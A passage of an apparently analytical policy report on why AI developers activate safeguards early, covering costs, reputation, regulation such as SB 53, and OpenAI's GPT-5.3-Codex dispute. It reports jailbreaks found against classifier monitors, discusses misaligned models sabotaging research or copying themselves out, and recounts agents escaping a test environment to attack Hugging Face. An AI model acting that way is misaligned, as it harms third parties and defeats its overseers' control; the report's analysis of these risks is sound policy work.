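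Suppose instead that the first developer's safeguards blocked so many customers that running them cost $35 million. The developer should leave them off, because they would bring only $30 million in benefits. Switching them on anyway to avoid wasting the $40 million already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

The second developer might also change its mind if it expected to use the same safeguards on five models. This model's share of the building cost would then be $8 million instead of $40 million, so A would fall to $28 million and building would barely be worthwhile. Anthropic's wish to prepare for later models follows the same logic. Its safeguards later protected Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

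### Why build them at all?

The low cost of activating the safeguards explains why developers could accept it, but not why they wanted to do it, since even $1 would be too much to spend on safeguards that brought no benefit.

Anthropic's if-then commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, may have had much of its effect before anyone had to decide about Opus 4, by making the safeguards practical enough to use when the tests were unclear. Sharma and colleagues describe their research as part of the company's commitments under the policy. Karnofsky says that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks, and he believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like it. In its February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic credited it with encouraging stronger safeguards and said it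 had put ASL-3 in place "at reasonable costs".

Karnofsky and Anthropic both have an interest in saying that the policy worked, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without it. But their account is plausible, because the commitment gave even a purely commercial developer a reason to build safeguards. Both companies expected to need them soon to release a model, and building them early reduced the chance that missing safeguards would delay a future product.

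That explains why a company would build safeguards, but it could still leave them off until it has to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted practice, and a developer can get some of that without blocking anyone. A shadow deployment, like the one Cunningham and colleagues used, shows how often a guard would refuse real customers. But the developer has to turn the guards on to learn who complains, who needs an exemption and whether a dozen busy teams can keep the system working.

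## Did declaring a risk help the developers' reputations?

Developers may also turn safeguards on early to look responsible. In the comparison above, R stands for the effect on reputation, which combines the reactions of several audiences. The same announcement can impress a biosecurity specialist and alarm a newspaper reader. Employees, recruits and business customers may react in other ways, or never hear of it.

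### Specialists and the press

OpenAI's decision won praise from people who work on biological threats. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran presented the company's approach as a model for other developers. Teran is a consultant for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological dangers. The first good practice Teran listed was rating the agent High without definitive evidence of risk. But Teran left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch someone misusing the agent.

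The general press was less flattering. In Fortune, Nolan began by saying that the agent could create spreadsheets, book travel and, "just maybe, build a biological weapon". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted the publication Transformer's remark that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies". Both articles mentioned OpenAI's precautions, but their headlines mentioned only the danger.

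No one appears to have measured whether the praise helped OpenAI's reputation more than the headlines hurt it. NTI has a much smaller audience than Fortune, but its readers probably include people whose cooperation a developer wants, such as outside testers and government officials. OpenAI could reasonably have accepted some public alarm in return for their trust, but nothing it has published shows that it reasoned this way.

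### Customers, staff and recruits

No published figures connect either company's early activation with revenue, sales or hiring. Total revenue would not show whether early activation helped, because each company introduced the safeguards together with a more capable product.

There is some evidence that business customers receive safety information when they choose a model. Microsoft sells access to many developers' models through its Azure cloud service. Microsoft tells customers on its page for xAI's model, *Grok 4*, that its own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it offers directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. That warning might put off a cautious buyer, but Microsoft offered the model anyway. The warning also concerns harmful content in general, so it is weak evidence of how customers react to a biological capability threshold.

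The evidence on staff and recruits is more about Anthropic's promises than its activation of ASL-3. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to unilaterally pause development if it could not meet its safety standards, some people in the field felt misled. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that people had been "making career decisions on the basis of" that commitment. Another said that Anthropic employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, described the policy as binding. Karnofsky replied that such claims were probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

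Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as "a matter of trust". A LessWrong discussion of the same title quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, saying he would "probably feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. These reactions suggest that some specialists, and perhaps some recruits, valued Anthropic's reputation for keeping safety promises. They don't show that anyone joined or stayed because the company had activated ASL-3.

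### Embarrassment

A company may lose a good deal by openly breaking a promise, even if it would gain little by keeping it. Karnofsky expected fear of embarrassment to push companies to build the safeguards they had promised, though he also hoped that if-then commitments would shape government policy.

Publishing details of the safeguards can also make them harder to weaken later. Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when colleagues later proposed new exemptions or changes to the classifier guards, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the report's next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk, though it didn't rule them out.

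Public embarrassment does not always make developers publish safety documents promptly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model and its safety testing, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the card was forthcoming, but a week later Google still had not published it. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the model's release. The criticism may have led xAI to publish the card sooner, or the company may simply have been late.

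Fear of embarrassment can even encourage threshold avoidance. Outsiders can easily tell whether a document is missing, but much less easily whether a company interpreted an unclear biology test too generously. A developer worried only about openly breaking its promise could therefore conclude that its model is below the threshold, so that it doesn't have to add safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder to rate a new model below their thresholds by saying in advance that they expected to reach them soon. OpenAI had repeated its warning only a month before it launched ChatGPT agent. If it had then rated a more capable product below High, critics could easily have asked why. The wish to avoid embarrassment therefore explains these two decisions better than it explains early activation in general.

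### Is the warning a kind of advertising?

A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, so some people suspect that such warnings are marketing. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport raised this question about Claude Mythos, which Anthropic initially offered to a group of business partners but not to the public. He was reacting to a *New York Times* column that gave Anthropic rare publicity by presenting the model as a stunning advance with major geopolitical consequences.

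The same suspicion could apply to the 2025 warnings about biological risk. They drew press coverage, and investors might have taken them as evidence that the models were improving quickly.

But a warning about biological weapons is an awkward way to advertise a product that books travel and fills in spreadsheets. Developers can demonstrate a model's abilities with coding or mathematics scores, without suggesting that it might help a terrorist. The accompanying safeguards also blocked some paying customers who had legitimate questions about biology.

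The companies' wording doesn't fit the marketing explanation especially well either. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind, which issued a warning in August 2025, added that creating such a threat in the real world "is not easy" and requires specialized knowledge, skills and restricted materials. A company trying to make its model sound as formidable as possible would have had reason to leave that out.

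Publicity may still have played a part. A warning can be accurate and still help sell the product, and a company can welcome attention it did not seek. To show that marketing drove the decisions, critics would need more evidence, such as internal documents or warnings that the company didn't back with real safeguards. No such evidence has come to light about Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions.

### When does a declaration show that a developer is careful?

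Economists use the term costly signalling for actions that reveal something about a person or company because others would find them too expensive to copy. For example, a used-car dealer can offer a long warranty cheaply if the cars are reliable, but would lose money on repairs if they weren't. Buyers can therefore learn something from the warranty that they couldn't learn from the dealer's word alone.

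Early activation is informative in the same way only if a less careful developer would find it too expensive. In the comparison, a careful developer has a larger H because it cares more about harm to other people. Ignoring legal effects, activation separates the two developers when

**p × H(less careful) + R < A < p × H(careful) + R**

The cost, A, has to be low enough for the careful developer to accept and too high for the less careful one.

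Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both developers put p at 10 percent and would gain $10 million in reputation by activating the safeguards. H is $300 million for the careful developer and $50 million for the less careful one. The careful developer would then pay up to $40 million for them, and the less careful one up to $15 million.

| Remaining cost (A) | Careful developer | Less careful developer | Does activation show who is careful? |
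|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | Activates | Activates | No |
| $28 million | Activates | Does not activate | Yes |
| $60 million | Does not activate | Does not activate | No |

Developers are therefore more likely to activate safeguards early when doing so is little burden, but early activation is then less informative. Observers who know that the burden was small should give a developer less credit, which would reduce R.

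The strength of the signal, though, depends on how much effort a rival would need to copy it. By May 2025 Anthropic needed fairly little further effort, but a rival that had not started building would have needed much more. Observers could therefore learn something about Anthropic from the building work. The signal was still imperfect, because a purely commercial developer that expected to need classifiers for later products would also have had a reason to build them.

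As classifier guards became cheaper, having them revealed less about a developer. Detailed evidence, such as results from tests and outside attacks on the safeguards and an account of what went wrong, is harder to copy. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI and "especially Anthropic" with publishing decent evidence that their safeguards against misuse were robust, though he thought neither had made a complete case. He was much less impressed by Google DeepMind and xAI, which said they had safeguards but gave few details.

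Similarly, if a company has little interest in reducing risk and makes a commitment only to look good, Karnofsky expects it to abandon the commitment once keeping it becomes painful. Keeping their biological commitments in 2025 was not very painful for Anthropic and OpenAI, so their decisions are weak evidence about what either would do if a threshold threatened a major product.

### Did the developers copy one another?

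Google DeepMind followed on 1 August 2025, ten weeks after Anthropic and 15 days after OpenAI. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge, in some scenarios, to reach an "early alert threshold". Google sets this alert below its capability threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties. The company said it needed more study to determine whether Deep Think had crossed that threshold and was taking "a precautionary approach" in the meantime.

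That was precautionary activation. Google added measures to block dangerous answers, monitored use for serious abuse, restricted abusive accounts and tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. Its security against theft already met the level its framework required, the second of five defined by the research organization RAND, so the declaration did not oblige Google to strengthen it. Stein-Perlman believed Google's claim about security but thought the level too low to stop criminal groups from stealing the model.

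Press coverage again confused an early alert with a crossed threshold. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* says at one point that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", although Google had reported only the early alert for biology.

The quick succession could reflect competition in safety. Anthropic had hoped from the start that its policy would begin a "race to the top", in which companies push one another towards stronger safeguards. It later noted that some developers had introduced biological classifiers similar to its own. But Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, and similar safeguards do not prove that one company copied another.

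Google could hardly have built its safeguards from nothing in the 15 days after OpenAI's launch. Even ten weeks would have been tight, since such work can take teams of engineers months. Google had probably begun preparing before either rival acted, so their example more likely influenced what it announced than which safeguards it had ready.

The models were also improving at about the same time. Deep Think beat Google's previous best model on every biological and chemical benchmark the company reported, and Google ran a full set of tests because the differences were "exceptional". OpenAI, Google and xAI all used SecureBio's virology questions, on which expert virologists average about 22 percent, so they were likely to see worrying scores within months of one another.

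But rising capability does not explain everything, since OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High but not o3, which was about as capable in biology.

The most likely explanation combines the two. As models improved, every leading developer had to consider whether to declare a risk, and the first declarations made it easier for the next company to do so as a precaution. Once Anthropic had announced its safeguards without any obvious damage, a similar announcement looked less risky. It also became harder for a company with similar test results to justify saying nothing. This is an inference from the timing, and no developer has said that a rival's announcement changed its decision.

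### xAI, Meta and Chinese developers

Other developers' statements about biology varied more.

| Developer and model | What it reported about biology | Safeguards it described |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 (August 2025) | Abilities well above human expert baselines | Filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | At or above human baselines on most tests | Refusal training and "initial" input filters |
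| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Could not rule out "high risk" before safeguards | Refusals, detection of persistent misuse, long-term monitoring |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | Below its own safety thresholds | Refusal training, with filters on some products |

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is frank about the model's abilities. Grok 4 scored 60 percent on the text-only version of SecureBio's virology test through xAI's service for developers and 71 percent in its web app. Despite this, xAI judged the overall risk of misuse low with its safeguards in place. It did not explain how well its filters worked. Stein-Perlman found that the model did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, but he allowed that xAI might have deliberately kept the safeguards narrow.

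Eight months later, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the filters as "initial mitigations". Grok 4.20 scored 54 percent on the virology test.

In August 2026, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on SecureBio's virology questions, about three times the experts' average. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) still puts the model below the company's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, and says this indicates "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds concern people without that training. OpenAI's indicative threshold for High on these questions is 31 percent, although xAI and OpenAI may have used different versions of the test.

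xAI's conclusion looks stranger beside its earlier draft framework, which gave 15 percent as an example of a possible threshold on the virology test (xAI, 2025). The two documents don't prove that xAI raised its threshold to keep the model below it. The 15 percent was only an example, and xAI may have meant it for a model with safeguards, whereas it tested Grok 4.6 without them. But if the virology score counts towards the 2026 threshold, as the model card suggests, xAI must have set that threshold very high. Among these developers, its conduct comes closest to threshold avoidance.

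xAI also competes for a good safety reputation. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) promotes results from LatchBio, a biology software company, which tested whether models could spot hazards hidden in ordinary-looking research tasks. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2 percent of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8 percent of the routine ones. No other model scored above 50 percent on both. That was a real lead, but Grok still failed to refuse about four in ten of the dangerous tasks. xAI says that it considers refusing legitimate biology as serious a risk as helping an attacker.

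LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself, while other developers relied mostly on separate moderation. Grok may therefore be better at detecting a disguised hazard from its context, but it may also have less protection if someone finds a way to manipulate the model.

Meta's approach was closer to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model might materially contribute to the chemical and biological threats in its framework. Meta therefore treated the model as "high risk" and had to reduce the risk before release. The report also says that the model "meets" the high-risk threshold, which sounds like a firmer finding. For the next version, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) explains that "reaching" the threshold means only that Meta couldn't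 rule it out. By then, Meta had come to the same conclusion about cybersecurity.

Meta also advertised its safeguards. Muse Spark refused 98.0 percent of requests on a test of hazardous biology, compared with 95.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta published unfavorable figures too, which makes its report more informative. On a general test of prohibited content, attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

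Much less is public about leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, and none is Chinese. The three companies do not appear to have announced a biological finding or safeguards comparable to those above. They may test their models privately, but outsiders can't judge a company against a threshold it hasn't published, so it doesn't risk the embarrassment of missing one.

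Many Chinese developers also let anyone download their models' weights, and users who run a model themselves can leave out the classifier guards. If such a developer declared that its model might help a novice make a biological weapon, adding classifiers would not be enough, and it might have to keep the weights private. The declaration would then be a far greater burden than it was for Anthropic or OpenAI.

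## Did law and regulation favour early activation?

Law could have favoured early activation in two ways. A developer may act early to influence future rules, hoping for a requirement it already meets or trying to prevent a harsher one. Or it may act because a law already in force would punish it for breaking its own framework. Both effects belong in G in the comparison above. The first requires evidence only that the developer expected new rules, while the second requires evidence that such a law applied to Anthropic or OpenAI in mid-2025.

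### Influencing future rules

Karnofsky hoped from the start that voluntary frameworks would inform regulation. He reasoned that governments would find it easier, both politically and practically, to require a safeguard if many leading developers had already adopted it. He thought the companies' existing practices would be the minimum if politicians wanted strict rules, and might be the best protection available if politicians had little interest in regulating.

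A developer could act on this argument out of self-interest. A company that has already built classifier guards might welcome a law requiring them, because its rivals would have to catch up. One that dislikes regulation might instead cite its safeguards as evidence that no law is needed. Either would behave just like a company that sincerely wanted better rules, so no one can infer the motive from the activations alone.

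Legislators followed industry practice. In California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), they found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The law made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed, while more modest bills that mirrored what companies already did became law.

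Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to opponents of the new bill. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, write that SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

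This supports Karnofsky's general argument, but the practice that became law was publishing a framework, which Anthropic had begun in 2023. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they set thresholds and how they apply safeguards based on their assessments. It does not require classifier guards against biological weapons or specify what a developer must do when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Nothing in these requirements suggests that they came from either activation. The activations may have helped persuade legislators that the danger was credible, since the law's findings mention biological attacks, but companies and researchers had been warning about such attacks for years.

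OpenAI has tried to influence legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. The request followed a serious incident in which OpenAI's own models had attacked another company. Both efforts came about a year after OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, and neither relied on that decision, so they are weak evidence of why OpenAI made it.

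### Which laws applied in 2025?

Three sets of rules now bear directly on developers' frameworks.

| Rules | Adopted | Duties begin | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published 10 July 2025 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement due a year later | Set risk tiers in advance, leave a safety margin, report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a framework, comply with it, make no misleading claims about it |
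| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework, follow it, report serious incidents |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to set an acceptable level of risk in advance and to hold back any model that exceeds it. The code's safety margin is meant to allow for uncertainty in the tests. Of the three, the code therefore comes closest to calling for precautionary activation.

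SB 53 mainly covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They can change their safety frameworks, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Failing to comply with one's own framework is one of the offenses that carry a civil penalty, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final version of the RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

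None of these duties applied when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 or when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July. Newsom signed SB 53 more than two months after ChatGPT agent's release. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June, but the governor did not sign it until December.

The EU rules are the only ones that could plausibly have favoured early activation. ChatGPT agent came out a week after the EU published its code and 16 days before the related duties began, so OpenAI knew it would soon have to explain to a regulator how it handled doubtful test results. That may have encouraged it to have its safeguards ready. But the AI Act gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into line, so the start date put little pressure on that launch. It explains even less about Anthropic's decision, since Anthropic had planned to use ASL-3 since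 February.

Older laws against misleading the public did apply in 2025. If Anthropic had told customers that it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy, then ignored the policy's rule about capabilities it could not rule out, someone could have accused it of deception. That would have been an untested claim about a voluntary document, and the risk was small compared with the other reasons for acting. G was therefore probably close to zero for the 2025 activations, but it no longer was by February 2026.

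### A cybersecurity model that OpenAI could not clear

Codex is OpenAI's line of models for writing software. The skills that let a model find and fix flaws in code also help it break into computers, so OpenAI's framework has a High threshold for cybersecurity as well as for biology. A model reaches the cybersecurity threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating either a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities.

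In November 2025, OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High threshold but expected its models to cross it "in the near future". It also judged the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High because the model did not operate consistently enough. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) closely follows the wording OpenAI had used for ChatGPT agent. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out. Altman was less careful when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which sounds like a finding that the model had crossed the threshold.

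This time OpenAI had a clearer rule for interpreting its tests. The three tests were a set of hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that the model had to break into from start to finish. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because real targets have defenders and are messier than simulations. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

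Irregular, an outside security company, ran further tests. The two sets of results are not equally striking.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application flaws (OpenAI) | Not reported | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated networks broken into (OpenAI) | 7 of 11 tried | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Irregular) | 80% | 75% | 72% |
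| Evading detection (Irregular) | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the hacking puzzles. Their scores differed by three percentage points on the web application benchmark, which OpenAI associates with consistency, the quality GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked. The main reason to treat the new model differently is therefore its substantial improvement on the simulated networks. In one network, it worked out how to attack a server by analyzing the server's software, which earlier models had managed only with hints.

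Irregular's results show no such jump. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had kept below High, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's categories, although Irregular gave the models different software to work with. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in a separate Irregular test of multi-stage attacks. "Cannot rule out" seems a fair description of this evidence.

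OpenAI based its misuse safeguards on the two-stage monitor it had built for ChatGPT agent. The system could send risky traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and people who often needed advanced security help had to verify their identity. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours, and OpenAI's own red-teamers found six. OpenAI still judged the remaining risk low enough, partly because it could detect and ban people who got past the safeguards.

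### What did the framework require?

The argument that followed was about a different kind of safeguard that OpenAI's framework also called for, protection against misalignment. A misaligned model might act against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, and it is more likely to succeed if it is good at hacking. This danger exists even if no customer can use the model, because OpenAI's own staff use it internally.

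OpenAI raised the problem itself in a note in the system card. It had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could seem to require these safeguards for "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this explicit in a later version of the framework.

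The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, did not accept this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53, then in force for five weeks, by releasing a High model without the misalignment safeguards in its framework. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

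Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Encode co-sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing it applied firmly.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said that the model had completed the full testing process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI based that judgement on proxy tests and the views of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

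According to the system card, OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged that such monitoring does not prevent harm and so would not be enough for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the framework required the misalignment safeguards for every model that is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI had by its own account not met the standard.

OpenAI also handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it did "not yet have evidence" of it, although its tests for autonomy were, if anything, less developed. The same document contains some evidence of long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center saw the model still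 making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.

OpenAI may nevertheless have been right about the model. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that it was very capable of sabotage when instructed but rarely acted deceptively on its own. OpenAI's internal monitoring also suggested that the model was unlikely to misbehave. But the issue under SB 53 is whether OpenAI followed its own rules, not whether the model was dangerous.

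OpenAI may have been more cautious about misuse than about misalignment because its misuse safeguards were closer to ready. It applied the misuse safeguards, which it had largely built for an earlier product, but interpreted the framework as not requiring the misalignment safeguards, which were unfinished. In the comparison above, A was small for the misuse safeguards and much larger for the misalignment safeguards. This explanation fits the pattern in the biological cases, but it is an inference, and OpenAI's staff may always have intended the narrower reading.

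### The outcome so far

It is unclear how much OpenAI's sincerity would matter under SB 53. The law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The text has no matching exception to the separate duty to comply with the framework. An honest misreading might therefore protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading people without settling whether it broke its own rules. A court would also have to decide what the ambiguous sentence meant.

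No court has been asked to decide whether OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. When Nolan contacted the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Bonta has since announced no case over the model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a second allegation by the Midas Project, made in September 2026 and concerning the Astra models. The group alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control.

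By then, an incident had made the dispute over internal safeguards seem more practical. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The disputed safeguards were meant for this general kind of danger, although the attack does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex needed stronger protection in February, because the July models were different and more capable. Critics again cited the wording of the framework, and Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and Johnston as saying that the July models appeared to have met its Critical threshold.

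Bonta opened an investigation and sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. The claim resembles the Midas Project's, but the complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that OpenAI is also accused of withholding information from investigators. No court has ruled on these allegations.

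The choice of law matters for other developers. A company's safety promises may carry legal weight even if a particular AI statute doesn't cover them or has not yet taken effect.

### When does the law reward a declaration?

The February dispute arose because OpenAI was cautious. If it had classified GPT-5.3-Codex below High, as it had GPT-5.2-Codex, the disputed sentence would not have applied. Outsiders might have complained that the tests were unclear, but they would have struggled to show a breach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The law relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

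Labelling a model High as a precaution can create duties that a state can enforce. OpenAI wrote that it was not certain the model had the capability, but its framework requires safeguards for models the company treats as High, and the law requires the company to follow its framework. Calling the decision precautionary doesn't obviously remove those duties.

This is a small problem for a developer that has all the required safeguards ready. It can declare the risk, apply the safeguards and point to its compliance if something goes wrong. But if a developer is missing one of them, the same law makes G negative, because once it declares the risk, the unfinished safeguard may be a violation. This gives the developer a legal reason to conclude that its model is below the threshold.

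The penalty under SB 53 is too small to decide many cases by itself. In the earlier invented example, delaying a release lost the developer $12 million in sales, while the maximum penalty is $1 million. A large company probably worries more about publicity, subpoenas and lawsuits than about the fine.

By contrast, rules against misleading statements give developers some reason to admit doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. SB 53, for example, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that announces its model is safely below a threshold may have to defend that claim later, which would be harder if its tests were weak. Saying "We cannot rule it out" is much safer. Such rules give developers less reason to act on that doubt, unless their frameworks say what must follow.

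Declaring a danger can also create evidence that a developer knew about it. In its complaint, California notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and accuses it of testing "models it knew to be dangerous" without proper oversight. The state objects that OpenAI allegedly failed to guard against a danger it knew about, though a lawyer might still conclude that companies should say less. A developer that declares a risk and then applies effective safeguards would be in a stronger position than one that does neither and turns out to have ignored its own test results.

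Developers can also reduce their legal risk by promising less. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but lets the company decide how strict its promises on each will be. Since the law punishes a company for breaking its framework, a vague promise is safer than a precise one. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI later issued a Frontier Governance Framework, which TensorFeed, a site that covers AI, describes as separating what the company has to do from what it chooses to do. Keeping a legal document apart from a broader policy may make it easier to change or fail to keep voluntary promises without breaking the law, though there are also ordinary reasons to do it.

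A law could encourage early activation more directly by making it harder to claim that a model is below a threshold. It could require developers to publish their evidence for that claim and have it checked independently. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make an affirmative case internally that a model was below the threshold. A law could also give developers that declare a risk in good faith a fixed period to finish any missing safeguards, with restrictions on the model's use in the meantime. SB 53 requires developers to summarise their risk assessments and any outside testers' involvement, but California dropped the independent audits that might have tested companies' conclusions.

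## What did developers do when a threshold threatened to delay or block a model?

In the cases discussed so far, developers that declared a risk early had most of their safeguards ready. In three other cases, developers had much more left to do or give up to put safeguards in place. Anthropic had thresholds above the 2025 biological one that implied a long pause in its work, and it rewrote its policy before finding that any model had crossed them. OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, although it could not keep classifier guards on them once they were on other people's computers. It concluded that the models were below its High threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said that a model called Astra might have reached its Critical threshold, and it accepted a delay.

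### Anthropic's higher thresholds

The two thresholds that mattered most were CBRN-4, described earlier, which covered substantial help for state weapons programs, and AI R&D-5, which covered models that could greatly speed up AI research. According to GovAI, Anthropic's working test for AI R&D-5 was whether a model could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic's policy gave few details of the safeguards required for either threshold. Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to mean protecting the model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps also resisting jailbreaks by those hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross both thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then. Anthropic would have had to pause development, possibly for years, or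 prioritize security so heavily that it could offer its models only in very limited settings.

He points to a RAND report that considered the highest of its five security levels impossible to achieve at present, and likely to require help from national security agencies. That doesn't settle whether ASL-4 security is achievable, because GovAI equates Anthropic's ASL-4 security standard with RAND's fourth level, not its fifth. But the fourth level is meant to stop states from stealing model weights, and the standard Anthropic met in 2025 did not even cover theft by its own privileged staff.

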